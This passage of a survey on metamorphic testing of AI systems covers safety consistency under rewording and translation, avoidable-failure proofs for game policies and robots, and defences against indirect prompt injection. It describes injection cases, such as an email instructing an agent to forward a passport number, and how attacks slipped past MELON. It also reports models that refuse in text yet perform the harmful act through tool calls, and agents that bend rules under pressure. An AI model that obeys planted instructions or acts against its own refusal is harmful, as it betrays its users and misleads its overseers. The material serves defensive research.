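| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

No single form of request was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou, Yao and colleagues made 20 comparisons between a model's answers to the original requests and its answers to the same requests in another form. Only six showed a statistically significant difference. The new form made the model safer in five of those, while Chinese translation made GPT-4o-mini less safe.

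On 13% of the requests (48 of the 370), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the original safely and at least one of the four new forms unsafely. For the other models, this share was between 5% and 9%. Average rates can hide such cases. Gemini gave fewer unsafe answers to each new form than to the original, so the rates alone would suggest that rewording was harmless or even helped. A metamorphic relation can detect these cases because it compares the forms request by request.

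Randomness doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers sent the original requests to two of the models five times, at the setting with the least random variation. No request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. The safety of an agent's behaviour is rarely this consistent when it repeats an unchanged task.

The models were also inconsistent on 250 harmless prompts from another benchmark. Of the prompts they answered in the original form, they refused at least one other version of 6% to 18%. When a model refused one version and answered another, Zhou, Yao and colleagues knew which response was right because they had ground truth on whether the request was harmful. They used a model judge as the oracle for recognising unsafe answers.

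It also gives a rough idea of how many forms a tester needs. A single form exposed, on average, 53% of the requests exposed by at least one form, and three forms exposed 85%. These figures are specific to this set of forms, three of which came from the same machine-translation software. A more varied set would probably have exposed more requests.

Chinese is among the languages best represented in training data, so the effect of translation may not be as modest for other languages. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2025) used translation as an invariance relation, sending 520 harmful requests in 74 languages to four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On average, the models complied with about 1% of the requests in English, French, Russian and Spanish, and with 28% in Bengali, Georgian, Nepali and Maithili. Those models are several generations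 old, and the gap may have narrowed since. But it was large enough that a tester who can try only two or three forms of a task should put one of them in a language less common in training data.

Multiple-choice questions make answers easier to compare. In *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*, Xing, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built LLMSafetyChoice, a set of 11,911 such questions about content safety in Chinese and English. They defined seven metamorphic relations, each of which transforms the questions, and tested 11 models on the original set and the seven transformed sets. Each language had eight question categories, which made 1,408 combinations of model, question set, category and language. They report that the relations uncovered subtle safety weaknesses. However, picking the safe option from a list is easier than producing a safe answer unprompted,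 and it is even less like carrying out a task safely.

### Relations taken from a developer's own claims

A tester also has to decide which behaviour is worth checking. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* presents a tool called LEST, which starts from system cards, documents in which AI companies describe how a new model behaves. The cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded 56 claims about self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and fairness. Outsiders could test 29 of these by prompting the models. Most of the others concerned the models' internal workings or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat. A widely used benchmark of harmful requests contained a relevant prompt for only 17 of the 29.

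The claims also determine what counts as a failure. One card states that models will occasionally comply with extreme attempts at misuse, so a harmful answer would confirm that claim. Checking for refusal was the right test for 11 claims, and the benchmark covered nine of them.

LEST edited 97 harmful requests to produce 1,836 variants. It swapped in synonyms, inserted or deleted adjectives and adverbs, switched between first and third person, paraphrased whole requests, or replaced one social group with another. The relation required a model that refused the original request to refuse the variant too. Both models refused more than 95% of the originals. Three automatic classifiers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variant. Three researchers reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19.

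So few survived for two main reasons. In many cases the classifiers had mistaken a harmless answer for compliance, but more often the edit had changed the request. Only 88 of the 312 flagged variants clearly kept the harmful intent of the original, compared with 134 of 150 in a general sample of variants. This gap is expected, because a model is more likely to answer a request that is no longer harmful, so a search for changed answers finds a disproportionate share of the faulty edits. Between them, the two models had refused the originals of about 3,400 variants. If 11% of these variants had lost their harmful intent, as in the general sample, there would be about 360 faulty edits. The researchers found that the intent had changed in 159 flagged cases, which the models would produce by answering fewer than half of those 360.

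The 19 confirmed cases came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and request (7%) and contradict six of the nine claims the benchmark covered. Even confirmed cases can be disputed. In the paper's main example, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to supply insults against one group but listed insults against another. The edits changed the group but also removed the statement that the user intended to use the insults, and the model presented its list as potentially useful for education or content moderation.

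These results cast some doubt on the 5% to 13% figure from Zhou, Yao and colleagues. They checked whether each reformulation kept the original intent, and leaving out those that failed hardly changed the totals. But they used the same model judge for this check as for scoring the answers, and nobody read the newly unsafe cases one by one to see whether the request was still the same. In LEST, that step removed most of the newly unsafe cases.

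LEST's edits would need even more care in tests of agents, because they are meant to preserve harmful intent and an agent's task may contain none. Deleting an adjective turns "delete the temporary files" into "delete the files", which could cover more files. Switching from first to third person turns "my old backups" into "her old backups", which the user may not have the authority to delete. Inserting "permanently" before "delete" means the deletion can't be undone. LEST used a small language model to discard variants whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, but a one-word change in a long request could easily pass such a filter.

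### Refusing a request and acting safely

All the safety results above concern what a model writes in reply to a single message, which may not match what an agent does. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models with access to tools and found cases in all six where the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through a tool call. When they strengthened the safety instructions, 219 such cases remained. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced the mismatch in models with downloadable weights, using plain harmful requests.

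*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts. In some settings, models made the unsafe tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat, and a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model chose an action. Restoring that signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models.

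So an invariance relation that compares refusals in text can hold even when the agent takes the forbidden action in one or both runs. The relation has to compare tool calls and their effects, as in the middle column of the table.

Most of these studies also start from requests that are harmful in themselves. The user in the disk-space example asks for something reasonable, and refusing would just leave the disk full. The danger lies in one of the agent's many actions, and rewording the request can affect any of them. A late refusal can even do damage, for example if an agent deletes the old copy of a database and then declines to install the new one, leaving the company with neither.

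## Can an easier version of a task show that a failure was avoidable?

An agent should not do worse when a change makes its task easier. This is a directional relation, not an invariance relation, because the agent may have good reason to behave differently on the easier version. Unlike the safety relations in the previous section, it has a proof.

A self-driving car that crashes hasn't necessarily driven badly, because the surrounding traffic may have made the crash impossible to avoid. To find out, a tester would have to know whether the best possible driver could have avoided it, and working that out is usually far harder than running a test. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) objected that earlier work on testing such systems had in effect assumed that a well-designed system can always avoid failure. They proposed comparing how the same system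 drives in slightly different traffic.

### The proof

A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action in each state. Eniser and colleagues tested neural network policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The tester needs a simulator and a failure condition that a program can check, such as whether a car has hit something. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts in state s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. The policy is at fault in s if P(π, s) > P\*(s). The tester can estimate P(π, s) by running the policy, but usually can't compute P\*(s).

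A state t is a relaxation of s if every policy on s has a counterpart on t that succeeds whenever the original does, given the same random events. This makes t no harder than s. Then P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s), because the best policy on s has a counterpart on t that fails no more often.

Now suppose that the policy under test fails more often on t than on s. Then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t).

The tester has observed the first inequality. The second holds because no policy does better than the best one, and the third because t is a relaxation of s. So P(π, t) > P\*(t), and the policy is at fault on t.

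Suppose a car crashes in 2% of runs in heavy traffic, and in 6% after the tester removes one of the other cars. The best possible driver would crash in at most 2% of runs in the heavy traffic, and so in at most 2% in the lighter traffic. At least four of the six percentage points were therefore avoidable. If the car crashed in 6% of runs in both versions, the comparison would not show that any of the crashes were avoidable, even if all of them were.

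The proof holds only if t is no harder. In the simulator that Eniser and colleagues built, removing a car never makes the task harder, because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so any sequence of driving decisions that avoided a crash before still avoids one. On a real road, removing a car might let the one behind it speed up, which could make the task harder.

### Testing policies in three games

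The testing tool is called π-fuzz. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, the dissertation of the original paper's first author, gives a fuller account of it and newer results. The tool works as follows:

1. It builds a pool of varied starting states. It usually picks a state already in the pool, takes a few steps from there, and keeps the new state only if it differs enough from all the others. Most of the steps are random, but one walk in five follows the policy under test, since random actions alone often lead to hopeless positions.
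2. It fixes the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events, and runs the policy from each state in the pool.
3. If the policy fails, the tool tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of the state, for instance with an extra car at a safe distance. If the policy succeeds on any of them, the original failure was avoidable.
4. If the policy succeeds, the tool can instead try 500 slightly easier versions. Any failure on one of these was avoidable.

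The changes have to be small, because a policy that fails in light traffic is unlikely to succeed after the tester adds ten cars, and one that handles heavy traffic is unlikely to crash on an empty road.

Fixing the seed makes the test fast, but a violation then shows only that some sequence of actions would have avoided the failure given those particular chance events. The policy could not have foreseen those events, so its decisions may have been sensible even though it failed. Enişer therefore also used a slower test that ignores the seed and estimates each failure probability from 30 runs.

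Enişer tested one well-trained policy in each of three games. The table gives the average number of avoidable failures that step 3 found in a 24-hour session.

| Game | Easier version | Avoidable failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Highway: drive along a two-lane road without crashing | One car fewer ahead | 73.5 |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower ground | 34.6 |
| BipedalWalker: walk over rough terrain without falling | Smoother terrain | 13.3 |

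Highway is simple enough for a program to explore every possible trajectory. This search found 82.0 avoidable failures on average, and π-fuzz caught about 90% of them. A cruder relation, which required the policy to choose the same first action in both versions, caught only 38.5. Step 4 found roughly 16,000 more failures in Highway, but hundreds of these can come from a single starting state, so there are far fewer than 16,000 separate mistakes.

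In LunarLander, a limited search showed that at least half of the policy's crashes from the pool states were unavoidable, so a tester would have been wrong to count every crash as a fault. For 99% of the failures that π-fuzz flagged in this game, the policy failed more often on the easier version than on the original across 30 runs.

The slower test found 631.6 faulty states in Highway, compared with 650.1 for an exact calculation. Its count may include false alarms, because the test makes up to 500 comparisons per state and flags the state if the policy does better on any one of the harder versions. With only 30 runs behind each estimate, some harder version will often look better by chance. The proof rules out false alarms only when the probabilities are exact, and Enişer leaves proper confidence bounds for estimates to future work.

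It's also less obvious that the other two games have true relaxations. When the ground is lower, the spacecraft can't just repeat the engine firings that worked before, because it still has some way to fall when it reaches the original ground level. A policy that lands safely from there very probably exists, but Enişer doesn't prove it.

The failures are crashes and falls, so this is evidence about safety, at least on a small scale. The method relied on a ground-truth check throughout, because the simulator reports each crash. It used knowledge of the best policy only in the exhaustive searches that measured how well it worked.

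Enişer also tried to repair the policies by starting some training runs from the faulty states. In Highway this reduced faults without lowering the reward. In LunarLander it helped only if one accepted a reward about 3% lower, and in BipedalWalker it didn't help at all.

Gross and colleagues applied the same test to Cart Pole, a game in which a moving cart must balance a pole. They treated a smaller initial tilt as easier and found over 100 cases in which the policy kept the pole up from the larger tilt but not from the smaller one. This relation is plausible but not proved, and it may not hold when the pole is already moving. For example, a pole swinging to the right may be easier to balance if it starts further to the left. The failures were losses of balance in a toy task, and the simulator detected these too.

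### Letting a program work out what is easier

Eniser and colleagues chose their relaxations by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives them automatically for classical planning. In classical planning, nothing is random, and a formal model lists every action with its preconditions, effects and cost. The aim is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost, so a policy is at fault if it fails to find a plan where one exists, or finds one with a higher total cost than necessary.

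Their method uses a dominance function D(s, t), a number that says how much easier t is than s. If h\*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan from s, the function must satisfy

D(s, t) ≤ h\*(s) − h\*(t).

The program compares states without ever computing h\*. It splits the planning task into small parts, calculates for each part how much better one state is than another, and adds up the results. In a delivery task, for example, having a parcel already on the truck might save at least the effort of loading it. The program does this calculation once per task and can then compare any two states with little computation.

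Let cost(s) be what the policy's own plan costs from s. The policy is at fault on t if

cost(s) − cost(t) < D(s, t).

Suppose the policy's plans cost 10 from s and 9 from t, and D(s, t) = 3. The costs differ by only 1, which is less than 3, so the plan from t is not optimal. An optimal plan from s costs at most 10, because the policy found a plan with that cost. An optimal plan from t costs at least 3 less, so at most 7, but the policy's plan costs 9. A plain relaxation would have missed this fault, because the policy did do better from the easier state, though by less than the required 3.

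D can also be negative. If t is harder than s, but by no more than 2, then D(s, t) = −2. A policy whose plans cost 10 from s and 13 from t is at fault, because a plan from t with cost at most 12 exists.

Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of test on this inequality. State morphing changes one variable of the state under test and runs the policy on up to ten such variants. Bound maintenance stores the lowest known cost of reaching the goal from each state it has encountered. Whenever one of these bounds improves, it uses D to improve the bounds of related states, and it flags any state where the policy's cost exceeded the bound.

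They compared both with search-based oracles, which look directly for a better plan than the policy's. The table shows the percentage of test states that each method flagged in four of the nine planning domains. The method in the search column tries to shorten the policy's plan, or looks for a plan if the policy found none.

| Domain | State morphing | Bounds alone | Bounds with a short search | Search | Bounds and search combined |
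|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

State morphing, the method most similar to π-fuzz, did poorly, partly because these policies were slow to run and ten variants were often too few. Bound maintenance was generally faster than the search-based methods, and in some domains the search took more than half an hour to overtake it. Combining bound maintenance with search was the most reliable method overall, but Eisenhut and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer purely metamorphic testing, because a search supplies some of the bounds.

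These results concern efficiency and task success, not safety. In principle, the cost could measure harm, such as the number of customer records destroyed, and the same inequality would then show that an agent had destroyed more than it needed to. But calculating D requires a formal model of everything the agent can do, which is feasible for a warehouse puzzle but hardly feasible for a company's server.

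The same reasoning can work without such a model. One relation in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* sends an agent on a detour. For example, the agent's plan for reaching a pillow might take 20 steps. The tester makes the agent walk towards another object for a few steps and then lets it continue to the pillow. If the whole trip takes fewer than 20 steps, the original plan was wasteful, because the agent has demonstrated a shorter one. In another version, the tester replaces one step of the plan with an irrelevant action, such as raising an arm, and again checks whether the agent does better than its original plan.

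### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control newer robots by taking camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple" and producing motor commands. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on two simulated robot arms, comparing 9,320 pairs of runs. Three of their five metamorphic relations require the arm's path to stay roughly the same when the tester replaces the verb with a synonym, adds an object away from the target, or changes the lighting. The other two require the path to change when the tester changes the instruction to "don't pick the apple" or moves the apple.

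The argument about avoidable failures also applies to some of these changes, though they are not intended as relaxations. A synonym leaves the table and the apple where they were, so each version of the task is a relaxation of the other. If the arm succeeds with one wording and fails with the other, the failure was avoidable. An extra object makes the task harder, if anything, so a failure after adding it does not by itself show that the arm could have succeeded. But if the object lies clear of the path that the arm took the first time, the arm could have taken the same path again, and the failure was avoidable.

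All source runs in the study had succeeded according to a ground-truth check on the final positions of the objects. The same check judged 4,295 of the follow-up runs to be failures. Valle and colleagues also tested whether the relations held, using three tolerances for how far apart the two paths could be. Their totals give the following shares of follow-up runs that violated a relation:

| Tolerance | Runs that failed the task | Runs that completed the task |
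|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 85% | 70% |
| 0.2 m | 59% | 40% |
| 0.3 m | 33% | 18% |

At the strictest setting, the relations caught most failures, but they also flagged 70% of the successes. The violation rates mean little on their own, because the researchers set the tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances measured in a preliminary analysis. The gap between the two columns is the useful measure, and it is modest.

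Some of the flagged successes did contain real problems. Two experts watched videos of a sample of 192 failures of both kinds. The ground-truth check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while violations of the relations often came with jerky movements, needlessly long paths or collisions. The ground-truth check had accepted runs with unstable grips or minor collisions because the object ended up in the right place. The relations uncovered some unsafe behaviour that nobody had written a check for, but a person had to watch the video to tell a collision from a harmless detour.

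### More time and more resources for language-model agents

In the disk-space example, adding temporary files that are safe to delete is a relaxation. If the agent freed enough space in the source run without destroying the only backup, but destroys it after these files are added, the failure was avoidable, because the actions it took in the source run would have worked again.

However, the agent could also have avoided the harm by doing nothing. A car at full speed may have no safe option, but an agent at a command line can nearly always stop and ask. If the failure condition is harm alone, almost every failure is avoidable and the proof adds nothing. The proof is informative only if the failure condition is "caused harm or didn't finish the task", because it then shows whether the agent could have finished the task without causing harm. The tester needs separate checks for safety and task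 success, and has to see which one failed, since an agent that merely gives up on the easier version is unhelpful rather than dangerous.

Showing that a failure was avoidable may not require an easier version of the task. Every task is a relaxation of itself, so if an agent destroys the backup in one run and completes the same task without damage in another, the damage was avoidable. This holds even though language-model agents behave randomly, as long as the environment behaves the same way in both runs. An easier version is still useful when the agent always does damage on it but rarely or never does on the harder version. Repeating a single task would not reveal this kind of systematic fault.

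Eniser and colleagues list adding resources and postponing deadlines as two other relaxations that a program could apply to many tasks. Neither is safe for every task. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011), a paper on automatic planning with numbers, shows that treating a higher value as easier works only if higher values are better for every condition and every effect in the task. If the goal is to get a number below zero, raising it makes the task harder. For an agent, a larger budget is a relaxation if the user only sets a maximum, but not if the task is to use up the remaining budget before the end of the year. Extra time can also do harm if other people keep changing the files while the agent works.

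A relaxation may also add dangerous options. Administrator rights don't make a task harder, because the agent can ignore them. So an agent that finishes safely with limited rights but does damage with administrator rights has violated the relation, and the damage was avoidable. A tester could use the tool failures in Gupta's ReliabilityBench in the same way, since removing a fault should not lead to more harm.

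### Does less pressure mean less harm?

Some experiments on language models already vary pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) sends agents system messages that describe approaching deadlines, shrinking resources or threats to replace the agent, at several levels of intensity. Runs at two of these levels would make a good source and follow-up pair for a directional relation that requires the agent to do no more harm at the lower level than at the higher one. If only the messages change and the agent's tools and files stay the same, anything it achieved under high pressure remains possible under low pressure.

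*GAIN* (2026) compares humans and language models in scenarios where following a norm conflicts with reaching a goal. The subject can comply, deviate from the norm, or escalate the decision to someone else. Humans complied 71.8% of the time without added pressure and 42% to 52% of the time with it. When they stood to gain personally, they deviated 20.1% of the time, up from 10.9%.

Language models reacted to personal gain in the opposite way. When offered an incentive, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss deviated in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases, and Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 deviated less often than they had without one. The researchers suggest that training has taught the models to avoid self-serving behaviour. Pressure also raised GPT-5's escalation rate from 31.3% to between 54% and 72%.

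These results refute the prediction that less pressure will not lead to more harm. The relation can still serve as a test, because a metamorphic relation used that way states how a system ought to behave. A model that breaks a norm only when nobody offers it a bribe could evidently have followed the norm without one too. If breaking the norm was harmful, violating the relation reveals a real fault.

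But the norms in *GAIN* are deliberately imperfect, and deviating from one is sometimes the better choice. Neither the deviation rate nor a difference between two deviation rates therefore measures harm. *GAIN* also reports averages over many scenarios, whereas the proof needs failure rates for the same scenario with and without the pressure.

Pressure from a message may matter less than pressure that builds up during a run, as the permitted actions take more time or resources or become impossible. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes the two. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) proposes that agents under the second kind may go on reasoning fluently and acknowledging the rules while reinterpreting them so that they can continue the task. Two agents that run on the same model can face quite different pressure, depending on what has happened so far in each run.

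A tester can't set this kind of pressure in the prompt, but could save the environment partway through a run, relax it, and let the agent continue. This is roughly what π-fuzz does when it starts a game from a state it reached by a series of moves. A language-model agent also responds to its own earlier messages, so the tester would have to restore the conversation along with the files. The proof by Eniser and colleagues assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, though they expect this restriction could be lifted.

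Starting the comparison in the middle of a run also changes what "avoidable" means. Suppose an agent fills the disk with its own downloads until the database is about to crash, and the only file large enough to delete is the backup. By then it may be impossible to finish without losing something, so a comparison starting there would not show that the agent was at fault, even though the problem was avoidable when the run began. A tester who wants to know whether the agent was to blame should therefore repeat the comparison from the beginning.

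No published study seems to have applied the relaxation proof to language-model agents. A tester who did so would still need a program or a person to establish that the deleted archive was the only backup, because the proof can't. If the safety check has no rule about backups, the agent passes both versions of the task, and there is no failure to explain.

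## Which changes should make an agent act differently?

When a change to a task removes the reason for an action, a dependence relation requires the agent to stop taking that action. If an agent deletes files because the user asked it to free disk space, it shouldn't delete them when that request is absent. If it still does, something other than the request must have prompted the deletion, perhaps text the agent read during the task.

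Some metamorphic relations for language models already require the output to change. In one of Terragni's examples, swapping the two names in a sentence about a one-way relationship, such as who employs whom, should reverse the relationship that the model extracts. For agents, researchers have used dependence relations mostly to defend against attackers who plant instructions in documents.

### Prompt injection

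Prompt injection is an attack in which someone slips instructions into a language model's input to make it do something its user never asked for. In the indirect form, an attacker who can't write to the agent directly puts the instructions in something it will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the day's unread emails and draft replies. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to the attacker. The model receives the request and the emails as one long text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

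Filters that look for suspicious wording catch only some of these attacks, because an attacker can phrase the instruction as routine office work. One attack that got past such a filter presented the theft of a company's Slack messages as an audit step to follow after a new colleague joins. A dependence relation avoids this problem because it checks only whether the agent would have acted without the user's request, however the instruction is worded.

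### Taking the request away

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a defence on this idea. They observed that when an injected instruction takes over, the agent's next action hardly depends on what the user wanted. If T is the user's request, A the agent's earlier actions and O′ the tool results containing the injected instruction, then

P(next action | T, A, O′) ≈ P(next action | O′).

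In an ordinary run, the action would be far less likely without T and A. MELON checks for this difference each time the agent is about to act:

1. It collects all the tool results so far and presents them as the contents of a single file.
2. It drops the agent's earlier actions and replaces the user's request with a neutral task: summarise the file, and follow any instructions in it.
3. It runs the same model on this masked version and stores the tool calls that the model proposes.
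4. It compares each tool call proposed in the original run with every stored call. If any two are similar enough, it raises an alarm and stops the agent before the call takes effect.

The original run is the source run, and the masked run is the follow-up run. A match between their tool calls is a violation. In the email example, the agent would propose sending the passport number in both runs, because the instruction is still in the email. It would propose a reply to a colleague only in the original run, because neither the neutral task nor the emails ask for one.

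Replacing the user's request works better than deleting it. Without a task, the model tends to treat the old tool results as examples to imitate and makes up further calls. MELON stores the masked run's tool calls because the two runs may reach the injected instruction at different times. The original agent may work on the user's task first, while the masked agent has no user task and starts on the attacker's immediately.

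MELON compares tool calls rather than text because an agent can describe the same malicious payment in different words from one run to the next. For the same reason, it compares only the recipients of an email and ignores the subject and body, while for a payment it compares the recipient and the amount. It converts each call into a vector and counts two calls as a match if their similarity exceeds 0.8.

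Zhu and colleagues wanted to interrupt only the runs in which the injected instruction had an effect. A simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever the masked run produced any tool call, would also interrupt the many runs in which the instruction fails and the agent carries on with the user's task.

### Tests on AgentDojo

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated agents for banking, Slack, travel and office work. AgentDojo combines 97 ordinary user tasks with various attacker goals to make 629 attack cases, and the researchers tried each with four wordings of the injected instruction. The results concern safety only in the sense of resisting an attacker. MELON needs no ground truth to raise an alarm, but the researchers used the benchmark's checks to determine whether the attacker achieved their goal and whether the agent completed the user's task.

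| Model | Attack success without MELON | Attack success with MELON | Task success under attack without MELON | Task success under attack with MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 69.08% | 58.78% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 46.50% | 36.29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 54.65% | 46.30% |

(All three models are now old. The figures are averages over the four wordings.)

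The averages for GPT-4o depend heavily on one attack wording, an "important message" that addressed the model by name and was signed with the user's name. Without a defence, this wording succeeded in 51% of cases, while no other wording exceeded 6%. MELON cut its success rate to under 1%, but task success fell from 54% to 33% because MELON ends the whole run when it raises an alarm.

That loss is overstated. Zhu and colleagues define task success under attack as completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. But without a defence, the 54% task success and 51% attack success for this wording add to 105%, so at least 5% of runs must have counted as both. Stopping one of those runs denies the user a result but also prevents the theft.

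MELON also interfered when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 78 of the 97 ordinary tasks without MELON and 66 with it. MELON raised false alarms on nine tasks (9.28%), which can explain at most nine of the twelve lost tasks. The masked runs roughly double the number of model calls.

Zhu and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing or changing them one at a time, using GPT-4o and the "important message" wording. Attack success was 0.95% with the full method, 1.75% without the store of earlier calls, and 2.70% when they deleted the request instead of replacing it. It rose to 17.33% when they compared whole replies instead of tool calls. That version also completed 78% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 68% for the full method, presumably because it raised fewer alarms, including false ones.

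The exact settings mattered much less. Attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% as the similarity threshold varied from 0.5 to 0.9. It stayed below 1.5% when the neutral task was translation, grammar checking or judging the tone of the text.

### Alarms about paying a bill

All nine false alarms came from tasks where the user asked the agent to act on instructions in a document. In one, the user asked it to pay a bill saved as a file, and the bill included instructions to make a bank transfer to a given account. In the masked run, the agent read the same bill and proposed the same payment.

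Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, because the agent is carrying out instructions that nobody has verified. Their argument is reasonable for another task, in which the user told the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list, because anyone who could edit the page could control the agent. It is less convincing for the bill, since the user wanted the agent to pay it.

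The bill also shows a gap in the reasoning behind the relation. The user's request would have led to the payment even if the bill had contained only an amount and an account number, and the bill's instruction led to it even without the request. An action with two sufficient causes still happens when either one is removed, so the fact that it happens without the request doesn't prove that the request didn't cause it in the original run.

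### Attacks that got through

Zhu and colleagues also analysed 66 attacks that MELON missed on the three models, all with the "important message" wording. In 72.73% of them, the attack worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the original run used information it had already retrieved, while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. In the rest, the agent either made up the information the attacker wanted or called tools that didn't exist.

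The number 66 is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the attack success rates for this wording correspond to about 22 successful attacks across the three models. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the breakdown is better evidence of how attacks evade MELON than of how many do.

Comparing the text as well as the calls would not be an easy fix, because the neutral task asks for a summary. If the user had also requested one, an honest summary would resemble the masked run's output and set off a false alarm.

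### How much does the error bound prove?

The subtitle of *MELON* describes the defence as provable. The proof applies to an extended version that uses n different neutral tasks, each acting as a separate detector. It averages their similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ_B be the expected score for a harmless action and μ_V the expected score for a malicious one, with μ_B < θ < μ_V. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives

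P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²).

The paper's example has 100 detectors, with μ_B = 0.3, μ_V = 0.7 and θ = 0.5. The exponent is −2 × 100 × 0.2² = −8, so both bounds are exp(−8), or about 0.00034. The paper gives 0.00018, but this error makes little practical difference.

The assumption that the detectors are independent is a bigger problem, and Zhu and colleagues don't defend it. Their detectors would be 100 runs of the same model on the same tool results. If a bill contains a request for payment, a model told to follow instructions will probably propose paying it whether the rest of the task is to summarise the bill or translate it. If an attack works only through text, none of the 100 masked runs will contain a matching tool call.

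If 5% of attacks evade every detector, the rate of missed attacks can't fall below 5%, however many detectors are used. The near-identical results with different neutral tasks don't show whether detectors share failures, because the paper doesn't report whether the same attacks were missed each time. The system in the AgentDojo tests used only one neutral task at a time, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

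### Keeping the request and weakening the document

A masked run tests whether the outside text is enough to cause the action. Several methods from 2026 also test whether that text is necessary for the action, by keeping the user's request and changing what the agent has read.

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, rewrites tool results so that they keep their facts but no longer read as instructions. For example, it rephrases an order to send a report as a statement about what the text recommends. It also turns computer-readable structures into ordinary sentences and can tone down claims that some step is necessary. It then reruns the same model to get its next action, with the user's request and the agent's earlier actions unchanged. If a tool call from the original run no longer appears, AttriGuard blocks it and lets the agent continue. If the same tool appears with different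 arguments, a model judge decides whether the call still serves the user.

This is an invariance relation, because an action that serves the user should stay the same after the rewriting. The relation should handle the bill better than MELON does, since the request to pay remains and the rewritten bill still contains the account number.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced attack success to 0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. However, the evaluation left out the hardest cases for MELON, which are attacks that work only through text and tasks where the user lets outside text fully determine the action. AttriGuard also lowered Llama's success on ordinary travel tasks by about 20%, because runs of up to 18 tool calls often varied for reasons unrelated to any attack.

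Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part of the input contributes to a proposed action. The influence of a part X on an action Y is

log P(Y | whole input) − log P(Y | input without X).

CausalArmor compares the influence of the user's request with that of each piece of outside text. It measures influence as the drop in the natural log of the action's probability when that text is removed, divided by the length of the action. Suppose the agent would send a file with probability 0.8. Without the request, the probability falls to 0.7, and without one web page, it falls to 0.01. Before dividing by length, the influence of the request is about 0.13 and that of the page is about 4.4, so the page probably caused the action. CausalArmor then removes the suspicious instructions from the page, hides the agent's reasoning from after it read the page, and asks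 for a new action. To save time, it runs this test only before consequential actions such as sending or writing.

Kim and colleagues warn that an action isn't a sign of attack just because the request had little influence on it. The agent may have misunderstood the task without any outside text pushing it towards the action. Removing a whole document can also be misleading. For example, without the bill, the agent wouldn't know the account number, so it couldn't make even a legitimate payment.

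*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of change. It compares up to four versions of each step, with the user's request either kept or replaced by a neutral question, and the tool results either unchanged or cleaned of suspected instructions. The clearest sign of an attack is that cleaning the results removes both the action the agent was about to take for the user and the action it proposed in response to the neutral question. AgentSentry also looks for gradual shifts over three steps, since an instruction may take effect long after the agent reads it.

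Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-4o, using three families of attack:

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks interrupted | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.17% | 0% | 50.40% |
| MELON | 0.95% | 23.71% | 30.25% |
| CausalArmor | 12.23% | 57.73% | 55.92% |
| AttriGuard | 4.15% | 25.77% | 72.29% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2.06% | 74.13% |

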